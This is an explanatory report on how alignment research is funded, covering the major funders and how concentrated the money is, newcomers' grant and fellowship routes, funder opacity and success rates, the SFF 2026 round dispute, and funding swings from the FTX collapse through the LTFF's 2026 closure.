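# How funder opacity and volatile funding shape who enters alignment research

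## Who pays for alignment research, and how do newcomers get paid?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay correctable. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), defines alignment as "steering advanced AI systems to reliably act as we intend them to". Researchers may, for example, search inside a trained model for the patterns that produce its answers (interpretability), or test whether a model only pretends to accept its training. The wider field of AI safety also includes misuse, computer security and policy, and most published funding figures cover that wider field.

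The large AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ alignment teams and pay for them out of revenue and investment. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do alignment research. Some independent researchers live on grants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes the nonprofits' dependence on private donors to US federal agencies' limited interest in alignment research. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, judged that most academic AI safety groups also drew on these donors.

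### The funders

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Except in the last row, the figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running tally by a platform that is itself one of the smaller funders. The last row's figures come from the government announcement and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

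| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly for Good Ventures | $409M, 232 grants | $1B (forecast) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M (approximate) | $200M (target from hiring materials it has since taken down) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Yearly rounds in which evaluators advise wealthy donors | $35M, 88 grants | $64M (main round) |
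| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M, 27 grants | $20M (estimate) |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | About $10,000 | $11M (estimate) |
| Manifund | Platform where projects raise money in public | $6M, 144 projects | $8M (estimate) |
| The Alignment Project | Pool of government, company and charitable money | Launched | Over £27M, about 60 projects |

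Only the Alignment Project is exclusively for alignment. Coefficient's $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) counts only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and reports that Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis, estimates that about 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI. The rows also overlap. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, some of which BlueDot may regrant, and Schmidt Sciences helps fund the Alignment Project.

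Even with those cautions, funding is clearly concentrated. Manifund lists thirteen funders whose 2025 giving totals about $566 million, and Coefficient accounts for 72% of it. The forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to 54%. Much of the change comes from a new entry, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and which Manifund lists at $250 million. By November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

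There are fewer separate fortunes behind alignment research than there are funders. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists one donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him as a second donor and gave $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. An employer that counts as well diversified may therefore depend on a few fortunes. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF.

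Few people make the decisions, too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient told job applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient has been bringing in other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they contributed over $200 million across all causes, but that money still passes through Coefficient's staff.

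Very little of this money reaches newcomers directly. Coefficient's 2025 grants averaged about $1.8 million, an amount suited to an organisation rather than an individual. BlueDot's *Grants* listed 1,473 awards totalling roughly $11.9 million by late November 2026, or about $8,000 each, including awards for biosecurity and journalism. The big donors support beginners mostly by funding the programmes that train them. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists BlueDot's courses and MATS, a research training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, among its past grantees.

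### From a first course to a job

A software engineer living outside the United States who decides in 2026 to move into alignment might start with an online course, such as BlueDot's on technical AI safety. These courses teach the subject and introduce people to one another, but they don't pay participants. To fund some free time, the engineer can first apply to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*. The form takes about fifteen minutes, and a decision takes about five days. BlueDot pays each grant as a lump sum of up to $20,000, though the average has been closer to $3,200.

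The next application, for a short fellowship, takes much more work. For the MATS cohort of winter 2027, applicants had until 6 September 2026 to submit their background, two longer written answers and the names of two referees, and to take a twenty-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the main technical track took one or two standard assessments, and MATS warns that the coding test alone takes three to five hours. They then applied to particular mentors, many of whom set their own interviews and work tests. Offers went out in November for a start on 19 January. People often reapply, and MATS reports that it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

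MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week for twelve weeks, or $19,200 in all, plus housing, travel and weekday meals. The summer 2026 cohort had been offered $15,000.

Fellows who want to stay at MATS after the main programme must apply again, for an extension of six or twelve months. The winter 2027 announcement lists funding of $7,680 a month plus computing costs. Applicants need a strong project and a mentor's endorsement, and about 80% are accepted. Even those who are accepted usually wait about two weeks between the end of the main programme and the start of the extension.

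When the extension runs out, at most about fifteen months after the fellowship began, the engineer needs a job or a grant in their own name. For years the usual place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose median grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. The LTFF closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications, as does BlueDot, whose Career Transition Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot asks for milestones, work samples and a budget, and interviews some candidates. SFF also supports individuals, but the researcher has to find a host charity to receive the money. In 2025, for instance, SFF recommended $230,000 for David Lorell's research, payable to the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure.

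Finally, the job requires its own application, with tests and interviews. If every application succeeds, the engineer will have made five requests for money or work: a rapid grant, a fellowship, an extension, an individual grant and the job. Many people skip steps, going straight from a degree or a technology company into a research post, and by MATS's own count most of its earlier alumni now work in the field. But someone who takes the whole route must persuade a new set of judges every few months for about two years, and is expected to produce the research that supports each application while preparing it.

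### What a grant lacks beside a job

BlueDot says its transition grants are "not a salary or a contract for services", and the grant agreement rules out any employment or client-contractor relationship. BlueDot issues no US tax forms and leaves recipients to work out what tax they owe. MATS likewise tells fellows to treat the stipend as a private grant, which may be taxable where they are resident.

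*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits add about 30% to an employee's gross pay, and that office space, travel and computing bring the employer's total cost to about twice the salary. Using the 30% figure, a researcher who has to cover the same taxes and benefits from a $100,000 grant has the equivalent of a salary of about $77,000. The difference will be smaller where the state provides health care, and larger if the grant must also cover office space and computing.

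How long funding lasts matters as much as the amount. Unlike most jobs, a grant ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Doctoral stipends are low (the average in computer science is about a fifth of median technical pay at OpenAI, according to Transformer), but students are promised them for years. BlueDot generally does not fund doctorates. Its transition grants require full-time commitment, so recipients cannot keep even a part-time job as insurance. Recipients who find a full-time job must return any unspent money.

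An individual grant comes with no employer to sponsor a work visa, so an engineer from abroad who wants to stay near the people they have just trained with may have to find an employer who will, however much the grant pays. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the US. MATS arranges J-1 visas, the US category for exchange visitors, for fellows in Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for London. BlueDot also lists more than twenty countries and territories, including India and China, to which it cannot send grant money.

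An employer can also protect researchers when a donor withdraws. FAR.AI can lose one funder and still make payroll from the others, at least for a while. Its employees and individual grantees both depend on soft money, meaning pay that lasts only as long as somebody keeps winning grants, but a person living on one grant loses all of that income at once if a renewal is refused.

### Opacity and volatility

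Funder opacity and volatile funding could both affect who enters alignment research. A funder is opaque when applicants can't learn their odds, the criteria, the timing of a decision, the reasons for it, or how to be considered at all.

The odds of getting funded are hard to state. A success rate, the share of applications that are funded, means little unless one knows who was screened out earlier. MATS's 80% rate for its extension, for example, covers only fellows who had already passed the first selection and then chose to apply. Funders may also disclose only part of their criteria. BlueDot tells applicants that its course alumni and active members of the community are more likely to win a rapid grant, but not how much more likely. Rejected applicants who are given no reasons cannot tell whether their proposal was weak or the budget had run out. Uncertain timing makes it hard to know when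 to give notice or sign a lease. An outsider may have no application form to fill in in the first place, since Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research.

Low odds are a different problem from opacity. A lottery that publishes a 2% chance of winning is transparent, but most people would still be unwise to plan a career around it. Opacity also varies with the applicant. Someone who shares an office with past grantees may have a fair idea of what a funder likes, while a stranger who has read only the funder's web page has none.

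Funding volatility means large, hard-to-predict changes in a funder's total budget, in its programmes, or in one researcher's income from grants. The end of a twelve-week stipend does not count as volatility because it is predictable, but whether the researcher will get more funding afterwards is hard to predict.

Budgets can grow while programmes close and individual researchers lose income. In 2026 the field as a whole had more money than ever, and Coefficient's AI budget was growing fast, but in September Coefficient closed its own call for career-transition funding and handed the programme to BlueDot. The UK government announced in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, but the project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A researcher who had planned around either programme could have lost a route to funding.

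Funder opacity and volatile funding could change the field through selection, which changes who enters or stays, or through adaptation, which changes what the same people do to get funded. Suppose half of a field's hundred researchers work on mathematical theory, and five years later only thirty do. This would be selection if twenty theorists left for steadier jobs and twenty experimentalists replaced them. It would be adaptation if the same hundred people stayed and twenty theorists switched to experiments because they thought experiments were easier to fund. Transformer, citing a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, reports a possible case of adaptation in which some academics who study language processing took up interpretability partly because students wanted advisers in it.

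Longer grants or a visa sponsor might keep theorists who would otherwise leave, but would do little for those who stayed and changed topic because they misjudged what funders wanted. A list of awarded grants cannot separate the two cases, because it omits people who were refused or never applied. Separating them requires records of the same people before and after a change in funding, and some count of those who considered the field and went elsewhere.

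## What can applicants learn about their odds and the reasons for a decision?

Most AI safety funders that take applications publish something about timing and criteria, but few publish enough for applicants to work out their odds. Rejected applicants are often not told why.

### Which funders take applications

Many large funders don't take unsolicited applications. Manifund reported on 1 November 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had no application route for AI safety work. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors, did not take unsolicited requests but accepted ideas by email. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also accepted emails but did not respond to most proposals. Longview and Schmidt Sciences had no AI safety calls open, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants for several donors, had no open application.

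These six funders account for about $710 million, or 38%, of the giving that Manifund forecasts for 2026. Most of the rest comes from Coefficient, which had open calls for some kinds of work, including training programmes and new organisations. The funders that took general applications account for about $142 million, or 8%.

When a large funder's money reaches newcomers through a training programme or an employer, the programme or employer chooses among the applicants and may use different criteria than the funder would.

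The table below shows the main routes open on 1 November and the decision times Manifund lists for them. Two of the routes are new. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026, belongs to a foundation in Berlin. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, lets several donors share applications and evaluators.

| Funder | How to apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Forms for rapid, career transition and seed grants | On average 5 days, 12 days and about 4 weeks |
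| GTR AI Safety Fund | Proposal of one to three pages and a CV | First response within 21 days (target) |
| Manifund | Public proposal that any donor on the platform can fund | Sometimes days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Form, open all year | 6 to 8 weeks, but slower at present |
| Lightcone Commons | Form, open all year, with decisions in rounds | About two months after the deadline (first round, as planned) |
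| Coefficient Giving | Calls for capacity-building, programmes and events | Within 3 months |
| SFF | Form, open all year, with one main round | About five months after the deadline |

If a funder doesn't take applications, researchers can't conclude much from not hearing from it. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had no open applications for technical safety research and only one person working full-time on grants in that area. One of its grantmakers gave these details in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an online discussion hosted by Linchuan Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers. The grantmaker warned readers not to assume that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

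### How to read the success rates

A few funders have published enough data to work out a success rate. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* covers the first round of the Alignment Project. The LTFF's last published rate is in Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024), and an earlier one is in Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023). Manifund gives figures for grantmaking.ai, which distributed $1 million in 2026 after a public review, and for the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on keeping AI systems correctable. For SFF, Manifund gives the number of grants, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, gives the number of proposals.

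| Funder and period | Applications | Funded | Success rate | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | All applications, including 143 screened out |
| Alignment Project, first round | 800+ | 60 | At most 7.5% | All first-stage applications |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | 100+ | 8 | Under 8% | All applicants |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | All applications |
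| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 1,000+ | 300+ | 37.4% | All applications |
| SFF main round, 2026 | About 200 | 115 | About 58% | Mostly proposals that had passed an earlier screen |

SFF funded by far the largest share of proposals, but nearly all the proposals in its count had already won a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, each with a budget from SFF, make these early grants, which guarantee applicants a place in the main round. UK AISI's Alignment Project also had two stages. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 (59%), almost the same rate as SFF's at the equivalent stage. The two funders' overall rates could still be very different, because SFF's figures leave out applicants who never got a Speculation Grant.

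The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applicants could easily misread this as their chance of getting one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them receive Speculation Grants, and the evaluators consider those 100 applications plus four others they like. Then 96% of the evaluated applications would have a Speculation Grant, but only 10% of applicants would have received one.

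The LTFF's acceptance rate depends on whether one counts desk rejections, the applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation. Excluding them raises the 2023–24 rate from 19.3% to 23.7% and the earlier rate from 37.4% to 50%. The higher figures are a better guide for someone whose project clearly falls within the fund's remit.

However it is counted, the LTFF's rate roughly halved between the two periods. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for such projects became scarcer, and again several times as its own cash ran short. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to about its early 2023 level by the time of their report. Someone who applied in September 2023 therefore probably had worse odds than someone who applied in March 2024, but the 19.3% figure covers both months.

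The average grant was about $30,000 at grantmaking.ai and about $549,000 in SFF's main round, where most recipients were organisations. Divided among all 581 applications, grantmaking.ai's $1 million comes to about $1,700 each. For that expected return, an average applicant might reasonably spend a day applying, but not two weeks. A newcomer would learn more from separate success rates for people with and without research experience, but none of these figures separates the two groups.

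### What funders look for and how long they take

For the Alignment Project, UK AISI assessed every first-stage application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. The 101 shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI staff to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Applicants can learn what to write about from the five criteria, but not how much each criterion counts.

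SFF publishes the priorities of its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, which include liability laws for AI companies and controls built into hardware. But it gives applicants no individual guidance and changes its evaluators every round. Past grantees must apply again, and SFF warns that new evaluators may see their work differently.

The LTFF was more open about how it made decisions. Its managers generally leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very excited about it and the others were neutral. For example, the fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering the field. One manager strongly supported the grant and two others who studied it closely were unconvinced, but it passed in a vote. An applicant who knew this would try to excite one reader, even at the risk of putting off others. But applicants couldn't choose who read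 their proposals, and the managers disagreed about which research was useful.

Lists of past grants help too, though they are incomplete. Thirteen of the LTFF's 141 grantees in 2023–24 asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. More importantly, the lists include only successful applications. An applicant who sees six funded interpretability projects can't tell whether the fund favored interpretability or had received a hundred such proposals.

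A published decision time is useful only if the funder keeps to it. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two of its 2026 AI safety calls that summer, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from either, though some applicants may have heard privately. Lightcone Commons had also published no results from its first round by then, about a week after the planned date, although at least one recipient had announced its grant.

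People argued about the LTFF's delays in the 2023 discussion. Zhang estimated that applicants waited a median of about one month and an average of about two, so some waited much longer than two months. On its website, the fund still promised a decision within eight weeks. A critic complained that after that deadline, applicants sometimes had to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening.

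Zhang accepted the criticism, but another manager thought it unfair. The fund had handled over 1,000 applications between January 2022 and April 2023, mostly with part-time staff, and its median response time was 29 days. A commenter who had raised money for nonprofits guessed that even a fund that took two months would be faster than about 80% of institutional funders. Both managers agreed that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations.

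The shortage of money caused some of the delay. The LTFF was holding applications that would have passed its old bar but not its new one, in case more donations arrived, and was trying to refer some of them to other funders. An applicant who had heard nothing for two months might therefore have been close to getting a grant or still waiting for someone to read the application.

### The SFF round of 2026

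A dispute over SFF's 2026 main round shows how little even the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, may know about an applicant's chances. While the round was still under way, one recommender, Zach Stein-Perlman, published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). He called the application "exceptionally long and annoying" and argued that its length kept promising projects from applying. The length also made applications harder to judge. Stein-Perlman probably read none of them in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

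Applicants waited about five months after the 22 April deadline for a decision, and SFF runs its main round only once a year. Stein-Perlman pointed out that many projects can't start or grow until they have at least a year of funding, and that plans change in five months.

Almost no applicant could predict how much money they would get. Each SFF recommender draws a curve showing how valuable it would be to give a project various amounts, and software turns the curves into grants. SFF sets the total budget and each recommender's share only at the very end. Small choices in drawing the curves can have large effects. One recommender at first assigned no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, but changed the curves after Stein-Perlman objected. A commenter who may have been that recommender thought the original curves made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticisms of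 SFF.

SFC replied with several corrections. It said that applicants request a Speculation Grant on the same form as the main grant and can skip the question about why they need money quickly. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. SFC added that Speculation Grants shorten the wait for some applicants, and that SFF's grantors had approved over $8 million of them in April and May. It defended the long form by arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention. Another commenter, used to US National Institutes of Health applications that can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's much easier.

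These corrections address some of the complaints about workload, but not the complaint about unpredictability, which the results supported. SFF had estimated that it would distribute $14–28 million in the main round, but it recommended about $63 million. The Freedom Track, for work on preventing concentrations of power and using AI to support human freedom, received $31.2 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. SFF considered every eligible proposal in all three tracks, including proposals that applicants hadn't marked for the Freedom Track.

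Applicants had some warning from past rounds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimates were low. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists eleven rounds reported between 2019 and 2024. None fell below its estimate, and eight exceeded it, three only slightly. But applicants could hardly have guessed that one track would get nearly eight times its upper estimate.

The eligibility rules were also unclear. Stein-Perlman mentioned confusing new policies, some meant to keep SFF from funding too many advocacy projects. On 9 September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", a backlash from some evaluators, and delays. SFC had also declined to handle some grants the evaluators had recommended.

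SFC asked a new panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, and early messages to evaluators suggested that the panel could approve or veto them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the panel only ever had an advisory role and attributes the mistake to confusion among SFC's staff. SFC invited organisations it had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and five of the nine have not agreed to be named. An applicant might therefore have lost a grant partly because an unnamed competitor gave a negative opinion.

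In October, SFF withdrew a published recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements, though the recipient had already received a Speculation Grant.

### Why funders keep quiet

The simplest reason funders tell applicants so little is lack of time. In 2023 the LTFF was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Zhang admitted that the fund rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants and gave only limited feedback to successful ones. An hour of feedback on each of the 666 applications it did not approve in 2023–24 would have taken one person nearly four months.

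Publishing statistics would take less time than writing individual feedback. Under one proposal sent to a funder, evaluators would score every application on the reasons it did well or badly, and the funder would publish the totals. These might show that most rejected projects had good topics but weak plans. Applicants could also request some of their own scores by automated email. This would work best for a funder like UK AISI, which already assesses every application against the same criteria. It would work less well at a fund that looks for one manager who is enthusiastic about a project, because an application could score well on everything and still fail to excite anyone.

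A shortage of staff time also can't explain why a funder would hide its success rate, which takes a few minutes to calculate from records it already keeps. Telling applicants that they had narrowly missed wouldn't take long either. The LTFF published invented examples of the kind of grant it had narrowly rejected, and by spring 2024 it expected to accept projects like them because its bar had fallen. A real applicant with a similar project would have had good reason to reapply, but only if someone had told them how close they had come.

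Funders also worry that applicants will exploit whatever they learn. If a fund announces that it values published papers, applicants may rush out weak ones, making publications a worse sign of ability. Zhang thought that the LTFF's openness made such exploitation easier, and described this as a drawback the fund had chosen to accept. Zhang also thought that SFF reduced the problem by changing its evaluators regularly. The risk is probably growing, since AI can now write a polished application in minutes. In its call for new organisations, Coefficient already screens out submissions that look AI-generated.

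However, if a criterion measures something valuable, applicants who try to meet it may improve their projects. When a funder asks for a clear plan, some applicants will submit empty ones, but others will plan their work when they otherwise would not have. Publishing the odds or decision times carries even less risk, because applicants cannot tailor a proposal to a 19% success rate.

Confidentiality can also make advisers more candid. SFC tells its evaluators how many panel members were for and against a grant, but shares each organisation's response only with its own staff and the donors, so that members can speak freely. This matters in a small field, where an adviser may later want to work with the applicant. Scientific journals address a similar problem by sending authors anonymous reviews. Anonymity is harder to keep when few people know a topic well enough to comment on it, but a funder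 could still summarise the objections in its own words.

The hardest cases involve applicants who look good on paper but have undisclosed problems. Zhang has described the LTFF rejecting projects that had at first looked promising, often because of surprising private information. Other funders or private donors later supported many of these projects. Explaining a rejection could expose a former colleague who provided the information, or bring a legal threat if the applicant disputed the facts. Another LTFF manager was reluctant to criticise applications in public because applicants had not expected that risk when they applied.

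If a funder gave reasons to everyone except applicants it rejected over complaints, those applicants would know that someone had complained about them. Giving reasons to no one prevents this, but it also means that someone who lost a grant because of a false rumour never gets to answer it, and that hundreds of people with ordinary rejections learn nothing because of a few difficult cases. A short standard reply could avoid some of this by telling every rejected applicant how the fund's bar had moved and whether they should apply again, without mentioning what anyone had said about them.

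## How sharply has funding for alignment research risen and fallen?

AI safety funding jumped in 2022, fell back when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, and reached a record in 2026. But the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) small grants to individuals peaked around the end of 2022 and had fallen to a few dozen a year at most by 2025.

### The FTX boom

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mostly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set a target of at least $100 million for the first year and raised the possibility of $1 billion. The fund was willing to support organisations and to pay professionals and students to leave their current work.

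The fund took applications for three weeks. About 1,700 people and organisations applied, and it chose 69 of them, or 4%. It then closed the form and had no plans to reopen it.

By mid-June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 worth $20 million for AI. Only 15 of the AI grants came from the open call, which ran for three weeks in March. Another 60 came from regrantors, a group of more than 100 people whom the fund had given budgets to award on their own judgement. The fund didn't publish a list of regrantors, so a newcomer who missed the open call had to know one or hope that one would get in touch.

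The Future Fund was a modest addition to AI safety funding in dollars. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a mid-2023 post, calculated that Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022 and the LTFF about $5 million. But Open Philanthropy made only 53 AI safety grants that year, and the Future Fund made more AI grants than that in under four months. Most of the Future Fund's grants were probably small, so its loss mattered more to individuals than its share of the money suggests.

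On 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing, the Future Fund's whole team resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some people who had been promised money never got it. Another commenter on the 2023 post recalled that some organisations were afraid to spend even the money they had received, in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. The commenter also thought that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had encouraged many people to join the field, and that they then had to compete for the money other funders had left.

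### The squeeze of 2023

Applications to the LTFF rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The growth began before FTX collapsed, but the collapse brought more applicants and made each decision harder, because rejected applicants had fewer other sources of funding.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3M |
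| Year to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 (11 months) | 825 | 141 | $5.4M |
| 2025 | Not published | 20 recorded | $1.2M |
| 2026, as recorded by 1 November | Not published | 13 recorded | $0.7M |

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grew very quickly up to early 2023. In 2021 it replaced its three rounds a year with year-round applications, and by the year to March 2023 it was receiving four times as many applications and funding a larger share of them. Over the following year, applications held steady at roughly 75 a month, but grants fell from about 22 a month to 13.

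When the fund's managers raised their bar for grants at the end of 2022, they estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. One person who had applied at the end of April emailed twice over the next four months and got no answer until they complained in public.

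Open Philanthropy added to the uncertainty in August 2023 by replacing its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer to add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million over six months. It had provided at least 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and both organisations wanted the LTFF to become more independent. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, expected other donors to give about $120,000 a month, which Open Philanthropy's matching would raise to $360,000. The managers thought they could find $1 million of good projects a month, so they expected a monthly shortfall of $640,000.

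Donors responded quickly. EA Funds (2023) reported on 13 September that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. By late December donors had used up the whole match. The worst of the shortage therefore lasted only months, but it came at a bad time for some newcomers. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said many of the applications waiting for money came from people who had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their research. He considered these applications better than usual and very urgent.

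*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* described the same change across the field. For years grantmakers had told the post's author that they had more money than good projects, but within a month or two that had reversed. The author therefore expected funders to see much less sense in grants for retraining and for junior people. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, and one commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they lacked grantmakers rather than money. Both accounts could be true, since Open Philanthropy made a few large grants and the LTFF made many small ones.

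### Withdrawals and shortfalls in 2024 and 2025

The LTFF's funding bar had come back down by spring 2024, but that June Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, announced that the field's largest donor, Good Ventures, would stop funding some areas (*An update from Good Ventures*, Berger 2024). Good Ventures is the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The announcement did not name the areas, so someone choosing a research topic could not tell from it whether Good Ventures would still fund that topic.

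Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research contests and helps participants turn their results into papers, nearly ran out of money in 2025. It could raise money for particular research projects fairly easily, but it depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF for its running costs. It had grown in line with its funding from 2022 to 2024, and it was confident that the LTFF would support it again because it had done more than its last LTFF grant required.

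The LTFF turned Apart down. By Apart's account, the manager who investigated its application ranked it second of all those they had handled, but the fund didn't have enough money for such a large grant. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. Apart appealed to the public for donations, and Manifund lists a $100,000 grant from one of its regrantors in June 2025 to keep Apart going. Open Philanthropy may have had doubts about Apart's work that it didn't share. But if Apart is right about the LTFF, it had assessed its own performance correctly and was wrong only about how much money the fund had, which it had no good way to check.

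Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) returned to grant rounds in early 2025, partly to give applicants predictable decision dates. It promised an answer by 31 March to anyone who applied by 15 February, and deferred most of the promising applications it already had to the new round. For a while the application form said that grants had to end by 31 August, and one applicant with money from several grants asked whether they would have to return whatever was left. The fund lifted the restriction in February. The day before the deadline, the fund's managers published *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025). When a reader asked about the next round, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wasn't sure but thought it would probably be in the next quarter.

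### How much of the LTFF's decline is real?

The LTFF's public database shows only 20 grants for 2025, but some of the fall is due to late publication. In mid-October 2026, the database showed $0.3 million of grants for 2026. Two weeks later, after the fund added seven older grants, it showed 13 grants worth $0.69 million. Manifund also found that EA Funds' chart of payments showed 18 grants worth $1.52 million for 2026, more than twice the database's later total.

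If the database understates 2025 by the same proportions, the LTFF made about 28 grants that year, worth $2.6 million in total. Manifund puts the LTFF's earlier giving at 100 to 200 grants and $5–6 million a year. Few grantees ask to be left out of the public reports, so private grants would not close the gap, and most of the decline is real.

Late data can distort estimates for the whole field even more. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco first concluded that grants from funders linked to effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed to missing sources, including up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. For 2022 to 2024, where the records are more complete, a commenter calculated that funding for the long-term future had fallen by 13%, a much smaller fall than the LTFF's.

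### Why the LTFF closed

When the LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times what it recorded giving in 2025. A lack of money probably wasn't the main reason for the closure, and Parikh doesn't give it as a reason in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

Parikh argued that the field had changed since 2017, when the LTFF started as one of few funders. Others now made large numbers of grants for technical research and career changes. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had just started. Parikh didn't want to hand the fund to full-time grantmakers under the same name, because its reputation rested on the judgement of particular people who spent most of their time on other work in the field.

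Parikh's remaining reason is more relevant to newcomers. Unusual grants, including those to individuals, companies and work close to politics, carried more legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund's grants. These grants often excited Parikh most, but he had started to limit what the fund would consider in order to suit the charity. Someone with no employer could therefore be harder to fund for reasons unrelated to their research.

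About three quarters of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest went to the new Transformative AI Fund, for which EA Funds appointed a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The fund expects most grants to be under $150,000, and argues that slow funding pushes applicants towards safer choices such as a doctorate. But it started with only about $1 million and had not published any grants by 1 November.

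The closure also disrupted donations. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose charities, had divided its Risks and Resilience Fund between the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was also closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the organization approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, but only one was ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Much of the money donated to the Risks and Resilience Fund after September 2026 will therefore be held until at least early 2027.

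### The boom of 2026

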